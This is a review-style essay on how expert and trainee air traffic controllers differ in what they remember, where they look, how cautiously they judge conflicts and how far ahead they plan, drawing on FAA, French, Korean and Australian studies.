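In the FAA experiments, researchers asked controllers about particular items. Triplett, Jaworski and Neville (2014), in *An Examination of Long-Term Working Memory Capacity*, instead asked experts to describe whatever traffic they remembered, in their own order, after working with radar and without it. Without radar, the controllers had to follow the traffic from radio calls and flight strips. They recalled an average of five to eight aircraft with radar and three to six without, usually with two or three details for each.

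Jaworski (2013), in *A Naturalistic Study of Long-term Working Memory Capacity*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. The participants were three retired controllers who now taught students. They had 23 to 34 years' experience and had last worked as controllers 10 to 23 years earlier. Each completed two scenarios with radar and two without, and described the traffic three times per scenario.

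With radar, the three recalled 83, 91 and 71 percent of the aircraft. Given the numbers they recalled, there must have been roughly seven to nine aircraft each time. The "capacity" of five to eight is therefore close to the number available and does not show how many aircraft an expert could remember in heavier traffic. The controllers in the 1998 experiment placed about 12 of 15 aircraft (80 percent) on their maps.

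Which details they recalled is more informative. Two of the three retired controllers gave an altitude for every aircraft they recalled with radar, and the third gave one for 78 percent. They mentioned speed for 27, 0 and 15 percent of the aircraft, and none mentioned it without radar. Nobody gave an aircraft's type or destination. Without radar, they recalled altitudes less often on average and recalled their instructions to the aircraft more often, perhaps because they had to work out each aircraft's progress from those instructions.

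They also gave call signs for nearly all the aircraft, but they read them from the flight strips, which remained in view. One explained, "You don't have to rely on memory for that." This was an accident of the experiment's design, but it shows how controllers save memory when they can use their normal equipment.

Controllers may not have forgotten the details they left out. The instructions suggested several things to recall, including altitude, speed and conflicts, but did not mention aircraft type. A controller who knew that a flight was a Boeing 737 may have thought it not worth saying. Direct questions, like those in the FAA studies, better test whether controllers remember a detail, while free description better shows what comes to mind first.

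### Do more skilled controllers remember more?

All these experiments tested only experts, so they cannot show how experience changes what controllers remember. A trainee might also remember most of the aircraft's positions and few of their speeds.

According to Gronlund and colleagues, the psychologist Bisseret, who studied controllers in France, reported in 1971 that highly skilled controllers recalled aircraft data better than average controllers did. Stein and Garland cite his 1970 work among several studies that link a controller's skill to the quality of their mental picture and memory for aircraft. They conclude that skilled controllers use the picture almost as a second display.

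These results count against the simple idea that experts save effort by storing less. Experts may still be selective, because a person can remember more in total and also choose better what to remember. But a higher total does not show whether the additional items were useful, or how much of the difference came from practice rather than from the memory controllers had before they started the job.

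A Korean study, *Expert-novice differences in visual information processing in air traffic control* (2010), compared expert and trainee controllers more directly. Participants saw a radar picture for five seconds and then drew what they remembered on a blank map of the sector. The researchers laid each drawing over the original to see how well the two matched. The experts remembered the aircraft in much larger chunks, and their drawings covered a wider area more accurately.

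Five seconds is too short to study each aircraft separately, so the test favors people who can take in several at once. It also rules out one explanation for the FAA results, that experts remembered more because they had given more instructions. The participants in this test had not been controlling the traffic, so the experts' advantage must have come from how they saw or stored the picture.

The method resembles a chess experiment by Chase and Simon (1973), which Jaworski describes. Strong players reproduced positions from real games far better than beginners did, but they had no advantage when the pieces stood in impossible arrangements. Their advantage therefore came from knowing chess rather than from better memory in general. The equivalent test for controllers would use a display that real traffic could never produce. If the experts' advantage disappeared, it would have come from their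 knowledge of traffic.

In a similar study of pilots, *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness*, Sohn and Doane (2004) measured both ordinary working memory and long-term working memory. Long-term working memory is a proposed skill by which experts store information from their own field in long-term memory and retrieve it so quickly that it seems to be in mind all the time. To measure it, Sohn and Doane showed pilots two cockpit displays, gave them another task for 30 seconds and then asked them to reproduce one of the displays. Only some of the pairs showed displays that could have occurred one after the other in flight.

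Expert pilots did better than novices on this test but not on the test of ordinary working memory. Ordinary spatial working memory also predicted situation awareness better among novices than among experts. Experience had apparently let the experts work around the usual limit on working memory without raising it. Controllers may do the same, but the evidence is weaker. Triplett and colleagues concluded that their results were consistent with long-term working memory, but that ordinary working memory alone might also explain them.

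Working controllers can place a dozen aircraft on a map from memory, but they do not seem to have exceptional memories for everything. In a review of controllers' memory, Galy describes a test in which 15 en route controllers in France tried to recall lists of unrelated words. From six-word lists, they remembered an average of 4.9 words after hearing them and 4.2 after reading them. From nine-word lists, they remembered fewer than four either way. The test had no comparison group.

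How they do it is less clear. The Korean result suggests that experts store aircraft in groups, and the task analyses also described experts grouping aircraft into events. Gronlund and colleagues looked for such groups in 1997 and found few. When asked to circle aircraft that belonged together, controllers marked an average of two groups of two or three aircraft and left more than 60 percent of the aircraft ungrouped. They also recalled aircraft at a steady rate of one every several seconds. If remembering one aircraft had brought the rest of its group to mind, they should have recalled aircraft in quick bursts with pauses between them.

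The team concluded that the layout of the sector guided recall. A controller can go through the map place by place, remembering which aircraft is at each. The timing evidence is imperfect because the controllers had to write down each call sign or other label as they went, which may have hidden the bursts. But we would expect few groups if only aircraft in a possible conflict form an event. Most aircraft are harmless most of the time, so a controller has no reason to connect them with others.

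The controllers formed this map very quickly. In one surprise test, they recalled 95 percent of the aircraft after a short briefing and just 30 seconds in charge of the sector, though there were only about five aircraft to remember.

The 1988 study by Means and colleagues suggests that how controllers group aircraft depends on their familiarity with the work. According to Stein and Garland, controllers who used radar grouped aircraft by whether they might conflict. Those who worked from flight strips alone, which they had not done for years, tended to group aircraft that were near one another. Trainees might do the same because they are also unfamiliar with the work. However, the study had only three controllers, and removing the radar also removed the picture that makes conflicts easier to see.

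### Do experts remember only the relevant data?

Experts remember where most of their aircraft are, including those that will never conflict with another, so the usual summary is wrong about position. It is only partly right about altitude. In a 1998 study, controllers remembered altitudes better for most of the aircraft that mattered, but in a 1997 study they could still give the exact altitude for 66 percent of the harmless ones.

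Experts also don't memorize much highly relevant information. A controller cannot give an instruction without the aircraft's call sign, yet the retired controllers read the call signs from their strips. Speed helps determine when two jets will meet, but controllers seldom remembered it exactly, even for aircraft in conflict. Both were available on the display or the strips. Experts seem to decide what to memorize based on whether they will need it and whether they can find it again quickly. Knowing where every aircraft is makes information much easier to find again, because the controller knows where to look.

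The evidence suggests that experts remember more aircraft and choose which details to keep. The evidence that experience increases the amount remembered comes from Bisseret and the Korean study. The evidence for choosing comes from the FAA studies and the retired controllers, but the researchers didn't compare any of these controllers with trainees. So controllers may learn to choose through years of practice, or they may do it from their first weeks because nobody could memorize everything.

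The missing experiment would give experts and trainees the same traffic and test what each group remembers about aircraft in conflict and aircraft that are not a factor. If trainees remembered the altitudes of both kinds equally well, experience would seem to teach controllers what to leave out. Trainees might even remember more than experts about the harmless aircraft. Gronlund and colleagues mention a study by Adelson (1984) in which novice computer programmers sometimes remembered irrelevant details better than experts. But if trainees favored the important aircraft as strongly as experts did and remembered less about all of them, experience would improve controllers' memory without changing how they choose what to remember.

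Such an experiment should also vary the amount of traffic. Sperandio found that controllers changed their methods as demand rose, but none of these memory studies compared the same controllers with few aircraft and with many. They show that experts remember some things and not others in a moderately busy sector, but not that experts forget more as traffic increases.

The answer would also affect how examiners judge trainees. If a memory test gives equal credit for every aircraft, a controller loses marks for sensibly ignoring the altitude of an overflight that is clear of all other traffic. Gronlund and colleagues recommended that such tests consider which aircraft matter and which data the controller needs in the situation. By that standard, forgetting the overflight's altitude might not count against the controller, but forgetting the level at which a climbing aircraft should stop would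 be a serious failure, even for an expert.

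## How do experts choose which aircraft to attend to?

Memory tests measure what controllers still know when the traffic stops, but controllers decide which aircraft need a closer look before then, often several minutes before. They can make much of this decision using only the altitude in each data block.

### Sorting by altitude

Suppose that four of the twelve aircraft in the earlier example are cruising at 33,000 feet, four at 35,000 and four at 37,000. While they all stay level, aircraft at different altitudes cannot conflict, so the controller has to compare each one only with the three others at its own altitude. Each group has six pairs, which leaves 18 of the original 66 to check. By reading twelve altitudes, the controller has removed almost three-quarters of the comparisons without ruling out any aircraft.

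If altitude divides *n* aircraft evenly into *g* groups, the number of pairs to compare falls to *n*(*n*/*g* − 1)/2. Uneven groups reduce the number less. With eight aircraft at one altitude and two at each of two others, 30 pairs remain, 28 of them in the group of eight.

According to Kang, Bass and Lee's *Air traffic controllers' visual scanning, aircraft selection, and comparison strategies*, controllers may select every aircraft at the same altitude, or only those that are also converging or close together. They then compare the selected aircraft's altitude changes, speeds, the angle between their paths, whether one is overtaking another, or where each will be later. Selecting only close aircraft leaves the fewest pairs to compare, but the controller may then be late to notice two distant jets heading for the same point.

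The shortcut fails when an aircraft leaves its group. If one jet climbs from 33,000 to 37,000 feet, the controller has to compare it with the eight aircraft in the other two groups and the three in its own, so the total rises from 18 pairs to 26. If three of the four lowest jets make that climb, the total rises to 42. Controllers in the 1998 memory experiment also recalled the assigned altitudes of such aircraft worst.

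Each added pair is also harder to judge. The controller has to work out when the climbing jet will be within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft's altitude and when the two will be too close horizontally. The aircraft conflict only if those periods overlap. The controller can avoid this work by stopping the climb below the next group, which brings the total back to 18 pairs, but the jet then has to wait for its higher altitude.

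### Where experts look

Eye tracking can show whether experts look at a radar display more selectively than novices. Van Meeuwen, Jarodzka and colleagues (2014), in *Identification of effective visual problem solving strategies in a complex visual domain*, recorded the eye movements of 31 controllers, of whom 10 were experts, 9 intermediates and 12 novices (Van Meeuwen, 2013, *Visual Problem Solving and Selfregulation in Training Air Traffic Control*). Each participant saw nine still pictures of radar traffic and, for each one, named the best order of arrival for all the aircraft as quickly as possible.

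The novices looked mainly at where the aircraft were going. Psychologists call this means-end analysis, which is working backward from a goal to find the next step. Experts seemed to work forward from the current traffic. They found the relevant information more efficiently, spent less effort on the rest, and treated related aircraft as a unit more often than the other two groups.

Experts and intermediates both found better solutions than novices, but the experts were faster than the intermediates and reported less mental effort. This fits well with the idea that experts economize, because they saved time and effort without giving worse answers. Solutions also varied least among experts and most among novices. The experts may have given similar answers because they recognized each situation and knew a good solution, but years of following the same local practices could also explain the similarity.

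However, participants had to put every aircraft in order, so they couldn't dismiss any as "not a factor". The experts were therefore selective mostly in which details they read, such as a speed or an altitude. The picture was also still, so participants didn't have to keep returning to aircraft as they moved. The study supports the claim that experts look selectively, but it can't show that they look less at harmless aircraft while searching for conflicts.

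In a poster on the same subject, van Meeuwen, Jarodzka and colleagues had predicted that novices would look at whatever stood out on the screen, intermediates would follow a textbook method, and experts would use shortcuts from experience. In the arrival task, however, the novices did follow a method, though an inefficient one.

Moving traffic is much harder to analyze because the target changes position while the eye moves around the display. In *Characterization of Visual Scanning Patterns in Air Traffic Control*, McClung and Kang (2016) developed a way to simplify a scanpath, the full record of a controller's gaze, into a pattern that matches how controllers describe their own scanning. When they applied it to experts at different levels of congestion, the scans sometimes changed from wide circles to narrower, straighter paths as traffic became denser. This suggests that experts search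 differently under load, but the study had no novice group, so it can't show that they learned to do this through experience. Novices in *Using scanpaths as a learning method for a conflict detection task* (2014) raised fewer false alarms after seeing experts' scanpaths, so the pattern itself may be useful.

### Looking without taking in

A controller who looks at an aircraft for a long time could be following a complicated problem or failing to understand a simple one. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* (Jarodzka, Holmqvist and Gruber, 2017) describes an experiment that shows why looking time is hard to interpret. Physics students judged whether statements about a formula were true, sometimes with a graph to help. They spent about 20 percent of their time looking at the graph when they were right and 19 percent when they were wrong. But they moved their eyes between the graph and the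 statement nine times when they were right and six times when they were wrong.

If controllers are similar, how often they look from one aircraft to another may reveal more than how long they spend on each, because a controller could study each of two converging aircraft for several seconds without comparing them.

Recent work has tried to detect such failures by tracking controllers' eyes. *Vigilant Air Traffic Control* (Li and Li) divides missed warnings in simulated control into three types: the controller never looks at the warning, looks but fails to see it, or sees it and misunderstands it. Each type needs a different remedy, since a brighter warning might help a controller who never looked but not one who misread it. A related study, *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025), used eye-tracking measures to sort controllers' responses to warnings into four types. Its best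 computer model achieved 80 percent precision, so about one in five of its classifications was wrong. Both studies examined warnings, which are meant to attract attention, whereas a harmless-looking aircraft that begins to climb may give no such signal.

According to the National Research Council, skilled controllers know where to look for information when they need it and it is available. They can still miss something if it happens where they do not expect it or if the display is too cluttered. Experience may therefore help controllers find the usual conflicts faster without making them much less likely to miss an unusual one.

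To control for viewing time, the Korean experiment showed everyone the same traffic for five seconds. The experts still redrew more of it. Experts thus seem both to look in better places and to take in more in the same amount of time.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A controller who has looked at two converging aircraft still has to decide whether to call them a conflict. In 1981 the psychologist Bisseret studied this decision with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between people's ability to tell conflicts from safe pairs and their readiness to report a conflict.

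Sensitivity is the ability to tell conflicts from non-conflicts. A controller with high sensitivity judges accurately how close two aircraft will come, and so rarely confuses a pair that will pass 3 miles apart with a pair that will pass 8 miles apart. The criterion is the amount of evidence a controller needs before saying "conflict". If two controllers have the same sensitivity, the one who needs less evidence will miss fewer conflicts but raise more false alarms.

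The usual measure of sensitivity is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). *H* is the share of real conflicts the person reports, *F* is the share of harmless pairs the person reports as conflicts, and *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. A person who guesses has a *d*′ of zero.

Matton, Gotteland and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of ATCO Training and Expertise on Dynamic Spatial Abilities*, report Bisseret's figures for qualified controllers who judged converging aircraft in a simulation. The controllers missed only 0.9 percent of the conflicts but raised false alarms on 68.4 percent of the harmless pairs. Those rates give a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.9, well above guessing but far from perfect. The controllers kept misses low by accepting many false alarms. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have raised false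 alarms on only about 17 percent of the harmless pairs but missed about 17 percent of the conflicts.

Bisseret then compared experienced controllers with trainees who had spent a year at school and two months in an operational center. He showed them still radar images, either singly or in a series that followed the aircraft minute by minute. In both formats, the experienced controllers were less willing than the trainees to call a pair of aircraft safe. Yet *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1* (Loft, Bolland and colleagues, 2007) reports that the trainees told conflicts from non-conflicts more accurately. So the two groups differed mainly in their criterion for calling a pair safe, and the experienced controllers' sensitivity to conflicts was, if anything, lower.

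Bisseret explained this result by proposing that experts estimate roughly and leave a wide margin, because a precise calculation takes time they would rather spend elsewhere. On average, they called a pair of aircraft safe only when they saw about 10 nautical miles, or 3,000 feet of height, between them. This wide margin lets them safely use rough estimates, which take less effort. An estimate that is wrong by 3 miles does no harm with a 10-mile threshold, but could let two aircraft get too close with a 5-mile threshold.

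The experts' measured sensitivity may have been low because they had stopped making a calculation they no longer needed, not because they had lost the ability to make it. Loft and colleagues also mention two experiments in which highly trained controllers missed 65 percent and 10 percent of conflicts. The experimenters had told them to count only pairs that would actually break the separation minimum, and the controllers mostly had to judge without their usual prediction tools. Experts may do badly when an experiment prevents them from applying their usual safety margin.

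### Why experts act on harmless pairs

Loft and colleagues tested the margin more directly in Brisbane, with 13 controllers who averaged 15.2 years' experience and 7 trainees with one year of training. Each person judged 36 pairs of aircraft cruising at the same altitude in an invented sector. The pairs would pass 0 to 20 nautical miles apart, 12 of them closer than the 5-mile minimum. Participants had prediction tools, and for each pair they said whether they would definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not intervene. Both groups always intervened in the real conflicts, but the experts were more likely than the trainees to intervene when the aircraft would pass more than 5 miles apart.

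The team attributed the difference to how much error each group allowed for in an aircraft's speed. In their model, experts assume that the speed could be 2 percent higher or lower than the display shows, while trainees allow only 1 percent. A jet at 450 knots covers about 112 nautical miles in 15 minutes, so a 2 percent error puts it more than 2 miles from where the controller expected it, and the other jet may be off by as much.

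The model matched both groups' answers closely, but the study's purpose was to calibrate the model, so the match does not show that controllers think this way. The study also included only seven trainees, and the team reported no significance test for the difference between the groups.

Bisseret had argued that trainees left smaller margins because, although they knew a missed conflict could be disastrous, they did not yet account for that risk in their working decisions. Loft and colleagues suggest that trainees trust the prediction tools too much. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling experts and trainees that the predicted speeds were exact. Experts should then narrow their margins if they had left them wide to allow for errors, but might keep most of the margin if they had left it because a missed conflict could be disastrous.

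Researchers disagree about how cautious experts are partly because they ask different questions. Stankovic, Rantanen and Ponomarenko (2011), in *Conflict Detection in Air Traffic Control*, distinguish judging the risk of a conflict from deciding to intervene. They asked 14 licensed controllers to make both judgments about the same situations. The average rating was 7.30 for risk and 9.27 for intervention, so the controllers were readier to act than their own risk estimates would suggest. But this comparison exaggerates the gap. The researchers collected three intervention ratings, for a change of altitude, a change of heading and both together, and kept only the highest, which will tend to exceed a single rating even when nothing else differs.

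Among the same 14 controllers, a more experienced group of seven rated the risk lower than the other seven did and paid more attention to vertical separation. This may not contradict Bisseret, because the controllers were rating risk rather than deciding whether to act. Experience could make controllers better at seeing that a pair of aircraft is probably safe, yet leave them inclined to separate it further. This is only a possibility, because each group had just seven people and the groups were apparently formed from the ratings themselves.

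The advantage of acting early is clearer with climbing aircraft. Stankovic and colleagues describe a later study by the Loft team in which controllers' decisions about aircraft climbing or descending through another's altitude did not depend on the predicted vertical gap. The controllers seemed to treat every such pair as a vertical conflict, and the Loft team argued that they did this to manage their workload. Climb rates depend on the aircraft's weight, the wind and the engine settings, and prediction tools are little help in estimating them, so a controller could spend a long time on an estimate and still not trust it.

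The experts here intervened in more harmless pairs, while those in the task analysis dismissed more aircraft as "not a factor". A controller can do both by spending less time on doubtful cases. Such a controller would ignore two jets that will pass 40 miles apart and give an early instruction to two that might pass within 8 miles, after which neither pair needs attention. A trainee with a narrower margin would leave the 8-mile pair alone but would have to keep checking it. Acting early saves effort only while the controller has room to move aircraft and time to talk to them. Loft and colleagues collected four-point answers that could have shown whether experts were more decisive in this way, but they merged them into yes or no.

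### Do experts simply judge motion better?

A simpler explanation for the experts' skill would be that they are better at seeing where moving objects will go, so they can pick out dangerous pairs quickly without any special strategy. Matton and colleagues tested this ability by having participants watch two discs move across a computer screen and say as quickly as possible whether the discs would collide. They would in 19 of the 50 trials.

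The participants were 275 trainees at the French civil aviation school, ENAC, and 14 controllers with an average of 10.6 years' experience. The table gives the average results. The *d*′ values are approximate because they are calculated here from the group averages.

| Group | People | Correct | Misses | False alarms | Approximate *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 129 | 87.3% | 6.7% | 16.4% | 2.5 |
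| Middle of training | 80 | 88.9% | 5.5% | 14.4% | 2.7 |
| End of training | 66 | 89.3% | 3.3% | 15.1% | 2.9 |
| Experienced controllers | 14 | 90.4% | 4.9% | 12.2% | 2.8 |

Beginners were already right 87 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Trainees at the end of the course missed significantly fewer collisions than those at the start, but the overall difference among the four groups was just short of statistically significant. Experienced controllers did no better overall than trainees at the end of the course.

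Matton and colleagues suggest that experience on the job reduces false alarms, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the groups' false-alarm rates was not significant, so the suggestion is based on the highest rates in each group. None of the 14 experienced controllers had a false-alarm rate above 23 percent, while about a fifth of the trainees had rates higher than any of theirs. If the groups were identical, about one trainee in fifteen would be expected to exceed the highest of 14 scores. A fifth would do so by chance only about 4 percent of the time, but the researchers found the pattern by inspecting the results, which makes it more likely to be a coincidence.

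Other evidence also counts against the motion explanation. Van Meeuwen's experts did better with still pictures. An earlier report, *Expertise differences in air traffic control* (Van Meeuwen, Jarodzka and colleagues, 2012), found that experts, intermediates and novices differed in performance and eye movements but not in spatial ability.

The disc test can't completely rule out the explanation. Most people answered within 1.5 to 4.5 seconds, but a controller may watch two aircraft converge for ten minutes. Judging slow movement on a radar display may be a different skill, and experience may improve it more.

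The experienced controllers also showed none of the caution that Bisseret had found. Their false-alarm rate on the discs was 12.2 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for Bisseret's experts on simulated aircraft. The discs carried no passengers, wind didn't change their speed, and the controllers lost points for a wrong "yes". If the controllers' caution were a general habit of predicting too many collisions, it should have appeared here too, so it seems to be specific to their work with aircraft.

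### Learning or selection?

As with the earlier comparisons, part of any difference between these groups could come from weaker trainees leaving. In the French study, 6 percent of the beginners, about eight people, missed more than a quarter of the collisions, and nobody in the later groups did so badly. Training may have helped such people, or they may have left the course. Without those eight, the beginners' average miss rate would fall from 6.7 percent to about 5.4 percent or less, which is as good as the rate for trainees in the middle of the course. Their absence alone would not explain the 3.3 percent rate at the end.

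The experienced controllers had also entered the profession about ten years before the study, perhaps after different selection tests and training. Bisseret's comparison has the same weakness. His experienced controllers may have become more cautious through their work, or instructors may have passed the trainees who acted early and failed those who waited too long.

Matton and colleagues recommend following the same trainees through their course. The study would also have to include people who fail or resign, since their early scores would show how much of the group's improvement came from their leaving. To test Bisseret's result, researchers would need to follow those who qualify for several more years, because his trainees had already finished a year of school and still left smaller margins than the experienced controllers.

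## Do experts plan further ahead?

The wide margins that experts leave suggest that they look further ahead than trainees, because a controller has to notice a doubtful pair of aircraft early to act on it early. The Redding team reached the same view in its task analysis of en route control, which named long-term planning as a mark of expertise. But the team's own counts seem to contradict this. In their comments on the two moderate problems, experts mentioned an average of 12.2 planning strategies, compared with 15.5 for the other controllers. On the first problem, the averages were 12.0 for experts, 16.6 for intermediates and 18.8 for novices.

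The overall difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). If the groups mentioned plans equally often, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about once in eighteen tries. The gap may also have little to do with planning in particular. Experts mentioned 21 percent fewer planning strategies than the others, but they also mentioned 20 to 23 percent fewer strategies overall, depending on which of the study's totals is right. Planning therefore seems to have made up about the same share of each group's strategies.

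Most of the gap probably came from the first problem. If 12.2 and 15.5 are simple averages over both problems, and the groups were equal in size, the experts stayed at about 12 on the second problem while the others fell from nearly 18 to about 13.

### Plans for the sector and plans for the next action

These counts weight every plan equally, although some plans are much larger than others. A short-term plan, such as sending one of two crossing jets down to 33,000 feet, concerns the next action and usually involves two or three aircraft. A long-term plan starts earlier and covers much more of the sector. A controller with three arrivals, two crossing jets and a departure might decide to hold the departure below the jets until they have passed, let it climb, and then bring the arrivals down underneath it.

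That is one plan, but it sets the order of half a dozen instructions. A trainee who handles the same traffic piece by piece might mention stopping the departure, slowing the second arrival, slowing the third, turning one of the jets and turning it back, which would count as five planning strategies to the expert's one.

The experts' plans seem to have been larger. In their FAA survey, *Air Traffic Control Specialist Decision Making and Strategic Planning* (2001), D'Arcy and Della Rocco note that the experts in the task analysis used fewer strategies, but that each strategy covered more control actions and more aircraft. This fits the first phase of the work, which the team reported in *Cognitive Task Analysis of Prioritization in Air Traffic Control*. Experts made more high-level plans than less skilled controllers, reconsidered them less often and used fewer backup plans.

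The description of experts as long-term planners depends partly on interviews in which controllers talked about their own work, and they may have described the plan they think a good controller would make. The lower counts come from comments on traffic that the controllers had just handled.

Findings on backup planning depend on the method used. More experience went with more backup planning in a survey, but with less in the task analysis. For the survey, D'Arcy and Della Rocco interviewed 100 qualified controllers, 68 of them en route, with an average of 17.6 years' experience. Sixty-five said they always tried to have a backup plan ready before giving the first instruction, and five said they sometimes did. These 70 averaged 18.4 years' experience, while the 16 who never made backup plans averaged 14.8.

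Both results could be right. The survey asked whether controllers prepare a backup plan, and an expert who always has one ready may seldom need to use it. The survey also included no trainees, so it compared experienced controllers with more experienced ones. But controllers may have said they make backup plans because it sounds professional, and nobody watched them work to check.

### Why might experts mention fewer plans?

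Experts may need less deliberation because they recognize the traffic situation. The psychologist Gary Klein proposed a model like this after studying firefighters, in which an experienced person recognizes the type of situation, thinks of the usual response and imagines carrying it out. If nothing seems likely to go wrong, the person acts. Otherwise, the person adjusts the response or tries another typical one, without comparing a full list of options. A controller who works this way would have fewer plans to talk about and less reason to reconsider them.

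The survey gives this explanation some support. Controllers with more experience said they more often used the first solution that came to mind when they saw a possible conflict. But the correlation was only 0.20, so experience accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. Only 51 controllers gave a percentage, which is normally too few for a correlation of 0.20 to reach the reported significance level of 0.04. The researchers may have included answers that other controllers gave in words.

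The invented airspace could also have made it harder for the experts to plan ahead. In the survey, controllers said experience had taught them when a rush was coming and made them more familiar with their sectors. Some complained that direct flights make planning harder because they move the crossing points where conflicts usually occur. An expert in an unfamiliar sector doesn't know those points or the daily traffic pattern, and so has much less to base a long-term plan on. This would explain why experts did not plan more than novices, but it does not easily explain why they mentioned fewer plans, since the novices did not know the airspace either.

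Finally, experts may plan so automatically that they leave much of their planning out of their comments. In *Planning in Air Traffic Control*, Gronlund, Dougherty and colleagues (2001) addressed this problem by splitting the job between two en route controllers. One made the plan and spoke it aloud, and the other carried it out. The planner had to say what a controller working alone would leave unsaid, because the partner could not act on an unspoken plan. However, having to brief a partner may make people plan more carefully than they usually do.

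Different experiments could separate the three explanations:

- To test the effect of the airspace, researchers could give the same experts similar traffic in their home sector and in an invented one. If local knowledge matters, the experts should make longer plans at home.
- To test for unspoken planning, experts and trainees could take turns as the planner in the two-person arrangement. If experts normally leave plans out of their comments, their counts should rise more than the trainees' counts.
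- To test recognition, researchers could stop the traffic without warning, ask for the controller's next five instructions, and then let the controller continue. An expert with a long unspoken plan should predict all five fairly well. One who mainly recognizes situations as they arise might know the first instruction but not the fifth.

For now, the difference in plan size seems the best explanation for the apparent contradiction. It explains both the low count and the first-phase findings without assuming anything about what the experts left unsaid. It also fits with recognition, because a controller who recognizes six aircraft as a familiar pattern can plan for all six at once.

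### How many minutes ahead?

A plan can be larger without reaching further into the future. To show that experts plan further ahead, researchers would have to measure planning horizons, or how long before an event controllers start to prepare for it. There is much less evidence on this.

Controllers keep flight information ready mainly for the next three to five minutes, and Stein and Garland treat strategic planning as only a secondary use for it. Experts in the 1998 memory experiment seem to have picked out conflicts that were still ten minutes away, but noticing a conflict does not mean they had a plan for it. The experiment also included no trainees, so it cannot show whether the ability to spot conflicts that early came with experience.

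D'Arcy and Della Rocco measured planning in actions instead of minutes, by asking controllers how much they had already planned when they took over a position from a colleague. The 58 who gave a number had planned an average of 3.5 actions, with answers ranging from none to ten. At one instruction a minute, 3.5 actions would take less than four minutes, but the plan could extend further ahead if it included an instruction for a conflict 15 minutes away. Of the controllers who said when they begin to form their picture of the traffic, most begin during the handover briefing and seven begin before it.

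When asked how experience had changed their work, 23 controllers mentioned better planning and 10 said they now acted earlier. They were recalling their own improvement, and the survey did not compare their answers with anything they had done as trainees.

Planning further ahead also has limited value because small errors in speed add up. If a jet's estimated speed of 450 knots is off by 2 percent, its predicted position will be off by 3 miles after twenty minutes, not counting the effects of wind, turns or pilot requests. By then the aircraft may also have left the sector. An expert who plans twelve minutes ahead may therefore be wiser than a trainee who tries to plan twenty.

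### Planning under heavy traffic

In the overload problem, the experts studied by Redding's team dropped long-term planning and concentrated on immediate action. Planning ahead thus seems to depend partly on spare capacity, even for controllers who know how to plan for the whole sector.

This complicates any comparison between experts and trainees in the same traffic. A problem that leaves an expert with time to spare may keep a trainee fully occupied, so trainees may plan one action at a time partly because they are busier, as an overloaded expert does. A fairer test would adjust the traffic until both groups reported the same workload and then compare their plans. If trainees began to plan for the whole sector once they had fewer aircraft, they would already have the skill and would need to free up time to use it, but if they still planned one action at a time, they would need to learn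 it.

Thirty-two controllers in the survey said they became more cautious under high workload, 19 said they acted early instead of waiting, and 12 said they planned more intensively. The questions were open-ended, so others may have done the same things without mentioning them in the interview. Some controllers made backup plans when they had enough time, and others made them when they were busy.

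Experience did not seem to affect how controllers chose a solution under pressure. The 43 who said they took the first satisfactory solution averaged 18.2 years of experience, and the 36 who said they considered alternatives averaged 18.0. En route controllers were more likely than those at and around airports to consider alternatives, perhaps because aircraft between airports usually leave them more time.

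Eleven controllers said they relied more on standard procedures and routes when busy. Sperandio had seen approach controllers do the same in a simulation. In light traffic they sent aircraft on direct routes, which meant considering each aircraft's performance, and in heavy traffic they switched to standardized routes and holding patterns. A standard route is in effect a plan made in advance, so a controller who uses one can keep traffic orderly for the next ten minutes without having to work out a new plan while the radio is busy.

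### "Wait and see"

Novices in the task analysis mentioned a "wait and see" strategy 13 times and experts twice. By the same rough test used for the "not a factor" counts, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But here too, one or two hesitant trainees could have made many of the 13 remarks.

Waiting can be useful. Suppose a controller expects two jets to pass 7 miles apart in ten minutes. A 2 percent error in one jet's speed could put it 1.5 miles from its predicted position, but with four minutes to go, the same error would be only 0.6 miles. By waiting six minutes, the controller gets a much better prediction and may avoid an unnecessary instruction.

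A controller who waits has to remember to look again, and a late turn has to be sharper. With ten minutes left, a 10-degree turn will move a jet about 13 miles to one side of its old path. With four minutes left, the same turn will move it only about 5 miles, and moving it 13 miles would take a turn of about 26 degrees.

Experts can use this delay deliberately, setting a time by which they must decide, keeping an altitude free in case the gap closes, and doing other work until then. A trainee may wait only because they can't tell whether there is a conflict or which aircraft to move. Neither a radar recording nor a count of "wait and see" remarks would distinguish the two. Researchers would need to ask each controller what change they were waiting for and what they would do if it did not happen.

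Qualified controllers do sometimes wait. D'Arcy and Della Rocco asked controllers what they did when unsure whether there would be a conflict, and 54 of 66 en route controllers said it was sometimes better to wait and see. Only 8 of 30 controllers from airport towers and approach units agreed. This does not contradict the task analysis, because a controller who sometimes waits may have no reason to do so in a 20-minute problem.

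Across all facilities, controllers who always acted at once had more experience than those who sometimes waited, averaging 19.4 years compared with 16.7. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of facility may explain it. Controllers from towers and approach units made up 22 of the 34 who always acted at once. If they were also more experienced than the en route controllers, the same pattern would appear even if experience had no effect on waiting.

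Controllers disagree about who takes more chances. Interviewers asked them whether experts or novices more often counted on two aircraft staying apart without making sure they would. Thirty-one saw no difference, 20 said novices and 15 said experienced controllers. Those who named novices averaged 20.1 years' experience, and those who named experienced controllers averaged 14.4, so people tended to attribute the habit to the group less like themselves.

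A near-collision in November 1975 shows how a deliberate delay can fail. D'Arcy and Della Rocco describe how a radar controller in Cleveland cleared an Eastern Airlines DC-10 to climb to 37,000 feet, through the altitude of an oncoming Trans World Airlines L-1011 at 35,000. The controller knew that the two might conflict but expected them to pass safely and planned to keep watching. Other tasks then distracted the controller, and a colleague took over the position one minute before the near-collision.

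The second controller noticed the conflict 50 seconds later and immediately told the DC-10 to descend. If both jets were flying at about 450 knots, they were closing at 15 miles a minute and were by then about two and a half miles apart. The DC-10's captain had seen the other aircraft a second before the instruction and avoided it, but the maneuver injured 24 people. The first controller had noticed the problem in good time, but the plan depended on somebody remembering to look again.

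## Do trainees reach their limit sooner, and where do experts fail?

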